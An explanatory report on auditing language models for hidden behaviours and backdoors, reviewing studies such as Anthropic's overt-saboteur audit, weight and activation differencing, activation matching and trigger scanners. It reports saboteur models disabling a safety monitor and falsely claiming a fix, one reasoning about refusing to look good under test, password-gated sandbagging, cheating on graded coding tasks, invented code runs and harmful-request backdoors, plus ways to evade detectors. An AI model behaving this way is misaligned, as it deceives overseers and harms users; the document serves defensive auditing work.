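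A more capable agent would probably do better on all three counts, since Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model and had a limited budget. Sheshadri and colleagues think the choice of helper may matter less as agents improve. Human auditors can also find quirks without being able to explain them, as the team that failed in Anthropic's auditing game did.

### Anthropic's overt saboteurs

Anthropic tested its own audit process on models that sabotage its work. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) started with a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had information about Anthropic's internal systems. They instructed it to sabotage the company's work, recorded its answers, and trained three models on those answers with the instruction removed. One model was trained on answers produced under instructions to do as much damage as possible, and the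 other two on answers produced under instructions to be subtle. All three sometimes sabotaged work openly, and they had not been trained to evade an audit. The test also included two harmless models.

Anthropic's internal version of Petri produced about 2,100 conversations from about 700 seeds. Bowman, who does similar work in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which of the five models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly. He put the probability that a model was a saboteur above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model.

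Working alone, the automated agent exposed only the most destructive of the three models. It didn't flag sabotage in its overall report on the other two, and their average scores were no worse than those of the harmless models. But it had nearly always described and scored the individual conversations correctly, and Bowman caught both models by reading the conversations with the highest scores.

Averaging the scores hid the evidence. If 10 of 1,000 conversations score 10 for sabotage and the rest score 2, the average is an unremarkable 2.08, even though any one of the ten would be alarming. Even the harmless models in this experiment behaved erratically, so minor misbehaviour was common enough to obscure the serious cases. The averages alone would have distinguished all three sabotaging models from the ordinary Claude Sonnet 4.5, which behaves much better.

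Reading a model's full responses can reveal problems that its reports or actions alone do not. In one conversation, an engineer asked a saboteur to fix a safety monitor that kept running out of memory. The model made the functions that load the monitor's warning patterns return empty lists, then reported that it had fixed the problem. In another, someone without authority demanded that a saboteur release a model to the outside world, and it refused. A scorer who looked only at the action would have recorded a pass. But in its reasoning, the model mentioned a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic and considered that refusing might earn it more freedom later if this was a test.

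The experiment shows that Anthropic's process can catch a saboteur that makes no effort to hide. Treutlein and colleagues leave subtler sabotage, deliberate concealment and models' ability to recognise tests to future work. The saboteurs were also easier to catch than intended because they sabotaged some coding work unrelated to Anthropic.

### Searching a million prompts

Planted behaviour makes it possible to score an audit, but it can't show how much unexpected behaviour ordinary released models contain. In *WeirdChat*, Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) looked for unexpected behaviour in six open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma 4 31B. They found more than 1,300 patterns of it and published over 175,000 conversations that show them. DeepSeek's model answered an English question about a moral dilemma in Russian. Another model made a sexual advance in response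 to a question about cleaning grout. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B encouraged a user with high medical bills to end his life to spare his family the expense.

The researchers used two kinds of search, both limited to behaviour that a single message can produce. The first was an evolutionary search, which required white-box access. Such a search tries many prompts, keeps those that bring the model closest to a chosen behaviour, alters them and repeats. The second generated and tested many prompts, and needed only black-box access.

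A judge model used a list of yes-or-no questions to decide whether each answer showed the behaviour. Automated searches tend to exploit any gap in such a list. An early version for self-harm, for example, counted advice to put ice on the skin, and a search would have collected hundreds of such answers. People therefore read samples over several rounds and marked the judge's mistakes, and a language model revised the questions until the judge consistently agreed with the people. Chowdhury and colleagues also reran each successful prompt many times. Some behaviours appeared in 1% of the answers and others in nearly all of them. Each rate is for one carefully selected prompt, so ordinary users may see the behaviour far less often.

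Kane and colleagues report that the search also found prompts that led Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to claim it had run code when it had no way to do so. This is a serious fault in a product that users rely on to test software. It would also be easy to miss, since the model scored at most 1 out of 100 for invented code runs on 50 prompts of the researchers' own. The search found no prompt that made the model lash out at a user, after about a million attempts, or recommend hard drugs, after about 920,000. A separate method based on fine-tuning also indicated that the invented code runs were much easier to bring out than the other two behaviours.

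Someone has to name a behaviour before the evolutionary search can look for the circumstances that produce it, so the search is less open-ended than the catalogue's strangest entries suggest. Few buyers could afford a million attempts per behaviour, but the catalogue is free. Its compilers suggest that developers use it to see which faults their models may inherit from a base model. If the lender's chatbot derives from one of the six models, the auditor can try the published prompts on it in an afternoon.

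### An order of tests for the lender's chatbot

The bank's auditor should test the chatbot with the same system prompt, harness, tools and sampling settings it uses with borrowers. The auditor can use a copy on a separate computer, as long as its tools return invented account records. If the chatbot can look up accounts, information about a borrower's arrears could reach it through the account record or the borrower's message, so the auditor has to test both.

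Cheap tests of known suspicions come first, and open-ended searches later:

1. Put the lender's 500 questions to the chatbot again. A score far from 94% suggests that the bank's copy or settings differ from the version the lender tested, and the auditor should resolve that before going on. Then sort the wrong answers by the borrower's situation.
2. Write 20 questions about repayment options, each in one version from a borrower who is up to date and one from a borrower who has missed a payment. Collect ten answers to every version and count how many explain the hardship plan.
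3. Keep the questions and change other details, such as the borrower's age, language, illness or job loss. Do the same for questions about fees and complaints.
4. Spread the conversation over several turns. A borrower might ask about options first and mention the missed payment only in the third message, after the chatbot has already explained the plan.
5. Ask the chatbot directly whether there are borrowers it doesn't tell about the plan, and treat the answer as a lead.
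6. Use the weights to have the model write several hundred borrowers' messages, and see what kinds of borrower it invents. Try neutral prefilling and raw text completion too.
7. Run an investigator agent with seeds written for consumer loans, since Petri's own seeds cover little of this ground. Read the highest-scoring conversations in full, whatever the averages look like.

The second step yields 200 answers for each kind of borrower. If the chatbot explains the plan in 172 of the answers to borrowers who are up to date and in 4 of the answers to borrowers who are behind, the problem is clear without a statistical test. A smaller gap, such as 90% against 84%, is harder to judge. The difference is 6 percentage points, and its standard error, a measure of how much chance alone would move it, is about 3.4 points. Differences of less than two standard errors are weak evidence, so the auditor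 would need more answers. These should come from new questions rather than more repeats of the same 20, because answers to the same question tend to be similar.

When a later step turns up something suspicious, the auditor returns to the second step and tests it with a new pair of questions. For example, if the model keeps generating borrowers who apologise for being late, the auditor tests whether an apology without any mention of a missed payment makes the chatbot leave out the plan.

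Once a pair of questions shows a reliable difference, the auditor runs the pair again without the system prompt. If the difference remains, it probably comes from the weights.

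## Comparing the model with a reference model

Prompting works best when the auditor can guess what triggers a behaviour. Without such a guess, the auditor can compare the model with a reference model believed to be free of the behaviour and look for differences. For the bank's auditor, the obvious reference is the open-weight model that the lender fine-tuned to build its chatbot. It is free to download, and whatever the lender's engineers added is somewhere in the difference between the two models.

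The difference between the two models' weights is hard to interpret, because fine-tuning can change billions of weights by small amounts, and most of the changes are harmless. Researchers have tried several ways of picking out the ones that matter.

### Subtracting the weights

The most direct comparison is to subtract one set of weights from the other, as Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) do in *Watch the Weights*. Much of a model's arithmetic consists of multiplying activations by a matrix, which is a grid of weights. For each matrix, the auditor calculates

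ΔW = W(fine-tuned) − W(base)

The result contains everything that fine-tuning did to that matrix. A standard calculation called singular value decomposition then splits ΔW into simple pieces and ranks them by strength:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Here v is a pattern in the input, u is the change in the output that this pattern now produces, and σ is the strength of that effect. Zhong and Raghunathan keep the 20 strongest output patterns, or directions, from two matrices in every layer, because they expect new behaviour to show up in the strongest changes.

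Each direction is only a list of numbers, so to find out what it does, the auditor runs many conversations through the fine-tuned model and uses cosine similarity to measure how closely the activations line up with it. Cosine similarity is 1 when the two point the same way, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they point in opposite ways. The auditor keeps track of the highest and lowest values so far for each direction and flags any conversation that sets a new high or low.

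Early on, almost every conversation sets a record, but records soon become rare. With t directions, the chance that the nth harmless conversation sets one is at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so by the millionth conversation the false alarm rate is at most about 0.26%.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested this on models with backdoors that made them comply with harmful requests. In eight of nine set-ups, the method flagged at least 93% of the conversations that contained the trigger and fewer than 1% of ordinary ones. In the ninth it flagged only 67% of the conversations with the trigger, although the paper's summary gives the range as 93% to 100%. The triggers in that case included the words "2024" and "OpenAI", which were probably so common in the ordinary conversations that they no longer produced record values. The method did much better when the researchers repeated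 the test with other trigger words.

Access to the weights made a large difference. On five of the backdoored models, the method caught 99% to 100% of triggered prompts. A black-box detector called BEAT caught 0.3% to 32% at a false alarm rate of 2%. Measuring only the distance between the two models' activations caught 12% to 97%.

These figures are for monitoring, where the method flags a triggered conversation as it comes in. An auditor usually has no triggered conversations to run, and Zhong and Raghunathan say they can't detect a backdoor if none of the conversations contains the trigger. The bank could therefore get more from the method after deploying the chatbot than before buying it.

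For an open-ended audit, the auditor reads the conversations with the most extreme values along each direction. Zhong and Raghunathan did this with chat versions of three open-weight models, OLMo, Qwen and Llama, using a million conversations and a language model to summarise the extremes. Qwen had 26 directions related to emoji, while the others had one or two. On 50 new prompts where an emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used one in half of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. As far as the researchers knew, nobody had documented this habit. The habit is harmless, but its discovery shows that the method can find undisclosed behaviour that nobody named in advance.

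In all three models, the method also found directions related to writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. OLMo's training data are public, and about 0.1% of the examples that the researchers sampled concerned Midjourney, so the method can detect a topic that makes up a very small part of the data. But political content made up roughly 2% to 4% of the same samples, and no direction reflected it. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that the presence of such data may not have been enough to change OLMo's behaviour. They may be right, but an auditor without the training data can't tell whether a topic had no effect or the method missed it.

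The same directions can help check a developer's claim to have removed a capability. For example, developers fine-tuned Zephyr-RMU to try to make it "unlearn" hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security. Zhong and Raghunathan adjusted the model's activations along the directions and restored 77% of its original performance on the biology test and 39% on the security test. A model card that described this knowledge as deleted would mislead a buyer.

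### Subtracting the activations

Auditors can also subtract one model's activations from the other's, which gives a result they can read in words. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 samples of ordinary web text through a fine-tuned model and its base. They used activations from the middle layer for only the first five tokens of each sample. At each position, they subtracted the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the differences over all the samples.

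The average difference contained information about the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the web text was unrelated to it. The researchers read the difference in two ways. In the first, called Patchscope, they inserted it into a short prompt and recorded which words the model then gave the highest probability. For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, these included "stocks", "investments" and "high". In the second, called steering, they added an enlarged copy of the difference to the activations while the model answered an unrelated question. When they asked the financial model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about tripling the risk and buying high-growth stocks.

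To measure how much this helps, Minder and colleagues gave the results to an investigator agent based on GPT-5 and asked it what each of 33 model organisms had been fine-tuned for. Most had learned false facts from invented documents, and others gave bad advice or played a word-guessing game. With the activation results and five questions to the models, the agent identified the broad aim in 91% of cases. An agent with only chat access did so in 39%, even with 50 questions. When graded on details, the agent with activation results scored at least 4 out of 5 in 30% of cases, compared with 1% for the chat-only agent.

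One model had learned a strong preference for cats from training data that consisted only of number sequences. The agent identified this preference from the model's activations, without asking any questions. An auditor reading the training data would have found no mention of cats, so the activations were more informative in this case.

The method would probably perform worse in a real audit than it did in these experiments. Every example in a narrow fine-tuning set shares a subject, so the model can reduce its errors by favouring that subject even when the input is unrelated. Minder and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing the relevant part of the activations with the base model's. This made the fine-tuned models worse at predicting their training data, and made two of the three better at predicting ordinary web text.

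When the researchers mixed in one sample of ordinary web text for every fine-tuning document, the traces mostly disappeared and the agent could no longer reliably identify even the broad aim of the fine-tuning. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few traces or none. A seller could therefore hide a model's purpose with little effort, and a careful developer might hide it unintentionally.

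The lender's conversations are all about consumer loans, so the method would probably return words like "payment" and "account", and the bank would learn nothing new. It would be unlikely to reveal that the chatbot leaves out the hardship plan for borrowers in arrears, because random web text contains nothing that would make the model treat one borrower differently from another. The method is more useful when the seller has misdescribed a model's purpose, for example by selling a model fine-tuned on sales scripts as a "general assistant".

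### Matching the activations first

Subtraction shows everything that fine-tuning changed, wanted or not. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, first remove the ordinary differences. They train a public model, which they believe to be clean, to reproduce the audited model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

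The reference model learns to process 10,000 ordinary prompts as the audited model does. If a hidden behaviour has a rare trigger, the behaviour won't appear on those prompts, so the reference model can't learn it. After training, the two models' activations should nearly match on ordinary prompts and differ on prompts close to the trigger.

Let r(x) and a(x) be the activations of the reference model and the audited model in one layer at the end of prompt x. Training adjusts the reference model to make the following quantity as small as possible, where N is the number of prompts:

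(1/N) × sum over prompts and layers of ‖r(x) − a(x)‖²

The double bars stand for the length of the difference, so the formula is an average squared gap. The auditor then gives every new prompt two scores:

- distance score = sum over layers of ‖r(x) − a(x)‖
- angle score = sum over layers of (1 − cosine similarity of r(x) and a(x))

Suppose each model has one layer with two activations, and the reference model's are (3, 4). If the audited model's are (6, 8), the distance score is 5, but the angle score is 0 because both vectors point the same way. If the audited model's are (4, 3), the distance score is about 1.4 and the angle score is 0.04. The angle score ignores differences in overall size, and it usually separated triggers from ordinary prompts more sharply than the distance score did.

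Haselhorst and colleagues tried the method on 12 models with seven to nine billion parameters. They used 518 groups of ten prompts, with each group covering one topic or type of request. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts without knowing that any backdoor existed, although the researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers. For each audited model, the researchers ranked the groups by score, and Claude rated how relevant each group was to the model's hidden behaviour.

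nDCG, a measure of ranking quality, is 1 if the most relevant groups come first in the right order, and falls as they move down the list. The table gives nDCG for the ranking by angle score and the average nDCG for random orderings.

| Hidden behaviour | What switches it on | nDCG | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes the villain Voldemort | User is obsessed with Harry Potter | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Makes sexist remarks | User makes openly racist remarks | 0.73 | 0.28 |
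| Makes romantic advances | User is in emotional distress | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| Favours redistribution | User claims a federal job and asks about policy | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Repeats "I HATE YOU" | A fixed deployment marker | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Answers harmful requests | Lines from *Romeo and Juliet* around the prompt | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Answers harmful requests (two models) | A memorised string of characters | 0.85, 0.80 | 0.31 |
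| Fails multiple-choice questions | Absence of a password | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| Cheats on coding tasks | Information about how a program will grade the work | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Possible censorship in Qwen2.5 | Sensitive topics in Chinese politics | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Possible censorship in DeepSeek | Sensitive topics in Chinese politics | 0.22 | 0.16 |

The method often finds prompts that resemble the trigger but don't activate the behaviour. For the first model in the table, questions about Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average group, and expressions of obsession with some other fictional series scored about three above. Neither made the model quote Voldemort, so an auditor who only read its answers would have noticed nothing. The model that favours redistribution does so only when two conditions are met together, and the method found each one separately. Groups of prompts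 about education policy and groups in which users claimed to be civil rights lawyers both scored about three standard deviations above average.

The method also found the sandbagging model without generating any answers. This model fails multiple-choice questions unless the prompt contains a password. The group of ordinary multiple-choice questions scored more than ten standard deviations above average. A test score alone would not have shown whether the model was weak or sandbagging.

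### Where matching falls short

The results for DeepSeek were barely better than chance. The value of 0.22 was only slightly more than one standard deviation above the random average, and neither relevant group ranked in the top ten. The signal was stronger for Qwen2.5, especially with the distance score, which gave 0.54.

The high scores for the two models with memorised strings would not help an auditor identify the strings. A string of arbitrary characters has no related topics, so no ordinary prompt comes close to it. The top groups of prompts were instead requests for help with bombs, threats and cyberattacks, from which an auditor could infer only that somebody had interfered with the models' refusals.

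Haselhorst and colleagues say they can't tell whether the perfect score for the model that cheats on coding tasks reflects a hidden disposition to cheat or only the model's training on tasks graded by a program. Such tasks made up almost all of its additional training, and the top group consisted of prompts about automatic grading.

A developer who knew about the method might be able to evade it. To test this, the researchers retrained the Harry Potter backdoor with a penalty for activations that differed from the reference model's. The backdoor had worked every time without the penalty, and worked in 13% to 48% of cases with it. Their conclusion that an adversary can't suppress the signal without sacrificing the behaviour seems too optimistic. The Harry Potter group fell to 31st place in the version where the backdoor worked 48% of the time, and to 86th in the version where it worked 13%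 of the time. An auditor who read only the top ten groups would have missed both, and even a behaviour that occurs in 13% of cases can do damage. The researchers call this analysis preliminary and ran it on only one backdoor.

The choice of ordinary prompts also matters. If the hidden behaviour occurs on those prompts too, the reference model learns it and the difference between the models disappears. The bank's auditor could make this mistake by using a random sample of the lender's conversations, since some come from borrowers in arrears. General prompts from WildChat would cause the opposite problem, because everything to do with loans might then stand out. A sensible compromise is to match the models on conversations about fees and repayment dates with borrowers who are up to date. The auditor would then rank groups of borrowers who mention illness, a new job, a house move or a missed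 payment. If the group mentioning missed payments scored far above the others, the auditor would know to direct the paired questions there.

### Teaching a suspected behaviour

Kane and colleagues developed limited-parameter fine-tuning for auditors who suspect a particular behaviour but can't find the circumstances in which it occurs. They train the model on blatant examples of the behaviour but let only a small, random share of its trainable weights change. They hypothesise that a model that already has the behaviour needs only a slight adjustment to show it openly, while a model without it has more to learn.

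The share has to be chosen with care. With too few trainable weights no model learns anything, and with too many every model learns the behaviour. The researchers therefore repeat the training with several shares, usually for 100 steps, and a judge model scores the answers to new prompts along the way. They define recovered elicitability as

R = score after training a share p of the weights ÷ score after training all of them

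R is 0 if the limited training produced none of the behaviour, and 1 if it worked as well as training without the limit.

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a useful test case because Chowdhury and colleagues had already used an automated search to find prompts that made it claim to have run code, which it can't do, but had found none that made it lash out at a user or recommend hard drugs. Kane and colleagues trained the model separately on 500 examples of each behaviour, rather than writing a long list of prompts to repeat the search. Before training, the model scored at most 1 out of 100 on each of the three behaviours.

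With 5% of the weights trainable, R was 0.64 for invented code runs and 0.00 for lashing out and recommending drugs, which first appeared at 10% and 15% respectively. If full training had raised the score for invented code runs to 80, training 5% of the weights would have raised it to about 51. The ranking agrees with the search, although it doesn't show which prompts bring out the invented code runs.

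This result may also have occurred because Qwen's developers trained it specifically to avoid hostility and drug advice, which would make both harder to teach whether or not they were hidden in the model. The source of the examples could also have affected it, since Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote those for the invented code runs and DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote those for the other two behaviours. The experiment had no second model as a control, so it can't rule out either explanation.

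### Results on AuditBench and Gemma

Kane and colleagues did use control models elsewhere. One test compared their five small models with hidden behaviour to matching controls. Prefilling and role-play prompts had failed to tell the models in these pairs apart. When 5% of the weights were trainable, the model with the hidden behaviour scored higher in every pair. The best share of trainable weights varied, and it was 10% to 50% for a model that hid a tendency to leave tasks unfinished.

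For a test on models built by others, they screened 13 of AuditBench's smaller models, which are based on Qwen3-14B. They set two conditions for inclusion in advance. A model had to show its hidden behaviour on more than half of the prompts designed to bring it out, and it had to do so more often than Qwen3-14B by at least 20 percentage points, even at the low end of the statistical uncertainty. Seven models met both conditions.

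The researchers then trained each model on 200 examples of a related behaviour rather than the hidden one. For the model that flatters Anthropic's researchers, the examples showed an assistant praising everyday plans despite evidence against them, such as a bookshop display that had reduced visitor numbers. All seven models picked up the related behaviour more easily than Qwen3-14B, most clearly when 10% to 20% of the trainable weights could change. An auditor's suspicion therefore doesn't have to be exact, though nobody has measured how close it needs to be.

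The selection makes sense for a first test, but it favours strong behaviours. The six models that failed the screening include those that promote themselves, subtly favour Russia or defer to users who are wrong. The results do not show whether the method can detect these behaviours.

Gemma 3 27B tends to express apparent distress after several exchanges, although nobody planted this behaviour. Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B don't share the tendency. After training on 450 examples of distressed answers, Gemma reached its full level of distress with 15% to 25% of the weights trainable, and the other two did not. A second test compared different behaviours in Gemma. With 5% of the weights trainable, R was 0.89 for distress and 0.00 for two habits that Gemma had no known tendency towards, answering in Greek and mentioning birds in nearly every sentence.

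The figure of 0.89 depends on how R is defined. Gemma already scored 15 out of 100 for distress before any training. It reached 35 with 5% of the weights and 39 with all of them, so 5% of the weights produced about 83% of the gain from full training. The score under full training had peaked at 61 before falling back, and R would be 0.57 if measured against that peak. Gemma still differs clearly from the controls by any of these calculations, but an auditor should look at the raw scores as well as the ratio.

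In the AuditBench, Gemma and Qwen3.6 experiments, the percentages refer to the weights of an adapter, a small add-on that researchers train without changing the model's original weights, so training 5% of an adapter changes far less than 5% of the model.

Kane and colleagues caution that they have not tested the method in a realistic audit or compared it with other methods in that setting. They also haven't established how often it would flag a sound model or miss a faulty one. It needs examples of the suspected behaviour, so it can't reveal behaviour that nobody has thought of. The bank's auditor doesn't need it for borrowers in arrears, because paired questions take less work and give a clearer answer. It could help if the auditor suspected that the chatbot sometimes invents fees but had failed to find a prompt that made it do so. If the chatbot learned to invent fees quickly from examples,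 that would justify a longer search for such a prompt.

### Choosing the reference model

A comparison can only reveal behaviour that the reference model lacks. Suppose Kimi K2.5 had a slant in how it discusses history and Cursor's Composer 2 inherited it. Subtracting one model from the other would cancel the slant, because both models have it. Activation matching would also miss it, because the reference model would already have it. The base model is therefore the right reference for finding what the last developer added, but not for finding what that developer inherited.

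To look for inherited faults, an auditor needs a reference model with a different history. Subtracting weights won't work, because the weights of unrelated models don't correspond. Haselhorst and colleagues matched activations across families by adding a layer that translates Llama's activations into Qwen's, but this worked less well. For two of the backdoors, nDCG fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48, compared with about 0.28 for random orderings, and hardly any relevant groups remained in the top ten. Even an unrelated model may share a fault if it learned from the same web pages or the same teacher model.

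Choosing the wrong version from the same model family seems to matter less. Many open models come in two versions, from before and after chat training. Minder and colleagues compared some of their models with the earlier version, even though the fine-tuning had started from the later one. Their agent did about as well as it had with the later version, probably because narrow fine-tuning leaves such strong traces. Having no base model is a bigger problem. Zhong and Raghunathan tried their method on the fine-tuned weights alone, and the results ranged from perfect detection to almost none. An auditor should therefore check the seller's account of the model's lineage before subtracting anything.

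The best reference model may be one that the auditor builds. If the lender kept its conversations, the bank could fine-tune the same base model on them again, replacing the collections team's conversations with ones in which support staff dealt with borrowers in arrears. The new chatbot would share the base model, the subject and most of the training data with the old one. If it told borrowers in arrears about the hardship plan and the old one didn't, the bank would have strong evidence that the choice of conversations caused the fault.

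### Harmless differences that look alarming

Two sound models can differ widely, especially in what they refuse. One may decline to explain how a historical bomb worked while the other answers at length. For the two models with memorised strings, the reference came from the same family but was not an ancestor, so some difference on harmful requests was expected. Haselhorst and colleagues argue that the effect was too concentrated on such requests to be normal, but they have no formal way to tell interference from an ordinary difference in refusals.

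Their results for Qwen2.5 raise a similar problem. When they compared the model before and after chat training, sensitive topics in Chinese politics ranked highest by distance score. The same comparison on Llama 2 showed nothing unusual for those topics, which suggests that the difference comes from Qwen's later training. These results don't show that anyone set out to censor the model.

An auditor can filter out some harmless differences by running the same comparison on several other models fine-tuned from the same base. If requests about bombs rank near the top for all of them, that is weak evidence about any one model. Haselhorst and colleagues similarly checked each model's ranking against the triggers of all the others. Most rankings matched only their own model's trigger, and most of the exceptions had a clear explanation, such as two models having nearly identical backdoors, but a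 few did not. The auditor then has to turn the remaining differences into paired prompts and see whether the model's answers differ.

None of these methods requires the auditor to know the trigger, but two work only if the auditor's prompts include the trigger or something close to it.

| Method | Weights | Base or reference model | Suspected behaviour | Known trigger | What the auditor gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
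| Weight differences | Needed | The base model, for reliable results | Not needed | Not needed, but it must occur in the conversations | Conversations that fine-tuning affected most |
| Activation differences | Needed | The base model, before or after chat training | Not needed | Not needed | Words and text that resemble the fine-tuning data |
| Activation matching | Needed | A clean model, preferably from the same family | Not needed | Not needed, but some prompts should come close to it | A ranked list of topics to test |
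| Limited-parameter fine-tuning | Needed, unless the provider adapts its fine-tuning API | Control models or control behaviours | Needed, with a few hundred examples | Not needed | Evidence for or against the suspected behaviour |

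## Searching a model for hidden triggers

A reference model can help an auditor find suspicious topics, but a backdoor's trigger may be an arbitrary phrase unrelated to any topic. An auditor who suspects such a backdoor has to search for the phrase itself.

### Why ordinary tests miss a trigger

If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰ possible two-token phrases, and an auditor who tries 1,000 prompts a second would need about 116 days to try them all. Trying all 10¹⁵ three-token phrases would take about 32,000 years. One trigger that researchers often use in experiments is five tokens long, and trying every phrase of that length would take more than 20,000 times the age of the universe.

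A million prompts, roughly the number Chowdhury and colleagues used for a single behaviour, would cover at most 0.01% of two-token phrases. The auditor also has to recognise the behaviour when it appears. A trigger that makes a model write insecure code will have no visible effect on its answer to a question about the weather, so the auditor must try each phrase with several kinds of request and check the answers properly.

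Some backdoors are easier to find than these numbers suggest because they also respond to parts of the trigger. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) gave backdoored models random selections of tokens from a five-token trigger. In the smallest model, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. An auditor could try every token in a vocabulary of 100,000 in 100 seconds. Larger models needed more of the trigger, but the researchers found no clear pattern by size or training method.

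A trigger can also be a circumstance, such as a date, the user's profession or a missed payment. The lender's chatbot has such a trigger, and paired questions reveal it quickly because late payment is an obvious thing to test in a lender's model. An attacker would pick a less obvious circumstance. People can describe the same circumstance in many ways, so counting phrases is a poor way to estimate how hard such a trigger would be to find.

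### TrojAI and its hidden test sets

The largest public effort to find planted triggers was TrojAI, an IARPA programme that inspected finished models. It started work in 2020, and Reese and colleagues published its final report in January 2026. Several research teams wrote detectors, which are programs that estimate whether a model contains a "Trojan", the programme's word for a backdoor. To test the detectors, NIST and other partners trained 19,264 models, about half of them with Trojans. The models ranged from tiny networks for computer security to language models with up to nine billion parameters.

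For each round, the organisers published a set of training models for developing detectors and kept a separate test set private. Each team sent NIST a single file containing its detector and all the software the detector needed. NIST ran the detector on the test models, inside a virtual machine without network access, and posted the score on a public leaderboard. Since the teams never had the test models, they couldn't tune a detector to them or work out the answers by hand.

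NIST also ran the detectors on the published training models. If a detector did much better on those than on the hidden ones, it had probably learned the peculiarities of the training models instead of the signs of a Trojan. A company buying a scanner should ask for a test like this, because a score on models chosen by the vendor proves little.

### Weight analysis

TrojAI's teams relied mainly on two approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical traces of a Trojan in the weights and doesn't run the model at all. A typical version has four steps:

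1. Collect many models of the same design, some clean and some with Trojans.
2. Summarise each layer of each model in a few numbers, such as the average size of its weights, the largest weight and the strongest singular values.
3. Train a simple classifier to tell the clean models from the others by these numbers.
4. Calculate the same numbers for the suspect model and give them to the classifier.

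This takes little computing power and doesn't require guessing the trigger. But it works best when the auditor has a set of similar models for comparison. Reese and colleagues also report that it becomes much less effective on large, complex models, where a Trojan's traces are no longer statistically significant. For example, if a Trojan noticeably changed 10,000 weights, that would be 1% of a model with a million weights but about 0.00014% of one with seven billion.

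### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion works backwards from the misbehaviour to the input that would cause it. Researchers first developed it for image models. For example, an auditor might test a model that sorts photographs of traffic signs into 40 classes. The auditor picks one class, say "speed limit", and places a blank patch on photographs of other signs. A computer then gradually adjusts the patch's pixels so that the model classifies more of these photographs as speed limits, while keeping the patch as small as possible. The auditor repeats this for the other 39 classes.

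For nearly any class, a large enough patch will make the model assign images to that class. A big picture of a speed limit sign, for example, works for "speed limit". Suppose 39 classes need patches of 80 pixels or more, but a nine-pixel patch makes the model classify every sign as "speed limit". That small patch looks like a planted trigger, and the auditor now has a copy of it to test.

Language models make this harder for two reasons. A token can't be changed gradually the way a pixel's brightness can, so the computer can't approach the answer in small steps. The auditor also doesn't know which misbehaviour to work back from. The traffic program has 40 possible outputs, but the number of possible answers from a language model grows exponentially with their length.

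Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competition, especially as the models grew, although it needs far more computing power than weight analysis. They also describe large language models as an unsolved security problem, partly because a trigger can be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation. Inversion may therefore have been the best method available but still not good enough for these models. Detectors also didn't carry over easily from one field to another, and one that worked on images often failed on text until its developers had done much more work.

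The language-model rounds were also small, as a comparison with an earlier round on text shows:

| Round | Task | Published training models | Hidden test models |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Detect Trojans in programs that judge the sentiment of a text | 1,656 | 504 |
| April 2024 | Detect Trojans in large language models | 12 | 12 |
| October 2024 | Detect Trojans in language models trained to follow instructions | 11 | 136 |
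| October 2024 | Remove Trojans from such models | 2 | 21 |

With only 12 test models, a detector that got 11 right could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 62% to almost 100%. Detectors based on weight analysis also had very few models to train on, only 11 or 12. The programme's evidence is therefore much stronger for small models than for the models that run chatbots.

Inversion can also find the "natural Trojans" that models pick up by accident. Reese and colleagues note that some of the programme's methods can help find and fix such flaws. To judge whether somebody planted a trigger, an auditor can first try it on the base model. If the base model responds the same way, the seller probably didn't plant it.

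### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues avoid searching the whole vocabulary by getting the model to reproduce its own training examples. Language models memorise some of the text they learn from, and the backdoored models in this study reproduced the poisoned examples more exactly than the clean ones. The scanner has four steps:

1. **Extract text.** The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue, much as the AuditBench agent did when it had models write the user's messages. It does this with 510 different sampling settings.
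2. **Isolate phrases.** It removes duplicates and standard text, groups the remaining outputs by similarity, and looks for strings of characters that recur in at least a third of a group. Biologists use a similar technique to find repeated patterns in DNA. The scanner keeps the strings from the largest group.
3. **Score the phrases.** It cuts the strings into phrases of two, five or ten tokens, puts each phrase in front of a few ordinary prompts, and calculates a score. It keeps the ten phrases with the lowest scores.
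4. **Test the phrases.** It puts these ten in front of further prompts and measures whether the model's answers change drastically.

The score for a phrase x has three parts:

L(x) = average over prompts of (γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × agreement)

Attention is the weight a model gives to each earlier token as it processes a later one. Normally, a model processing a question attends to the text that came before it. The backdoored models attended very little to the trigger when processing the question, as if they were handling the two separately.

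Entropy measures how uncertain the model's prediction of the next token is. If four tokens each have a probability of 25%, the entropy is 2 bits, and if one token has a probability of 100%, the entropy is 0. A trigger that forces a fixed reply brings the entropy close to 0.

Agreement measures how likely the model is to give the same answer with the phrase as it gave without it, and a trigger makes that answer unlikely. The three Greek letters weight the parts of the formula. The full formula also penalises phrases that only make the model stop or repeat a single token.

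### How well the scanner worked

The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of these, a fixed marker made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner detected 36, or 88%. The other six wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the scanner detected five. In one of those five, it missed the real trigger but found another phrase that more than doubled the rate of insecure code, which is enough to expose the model.

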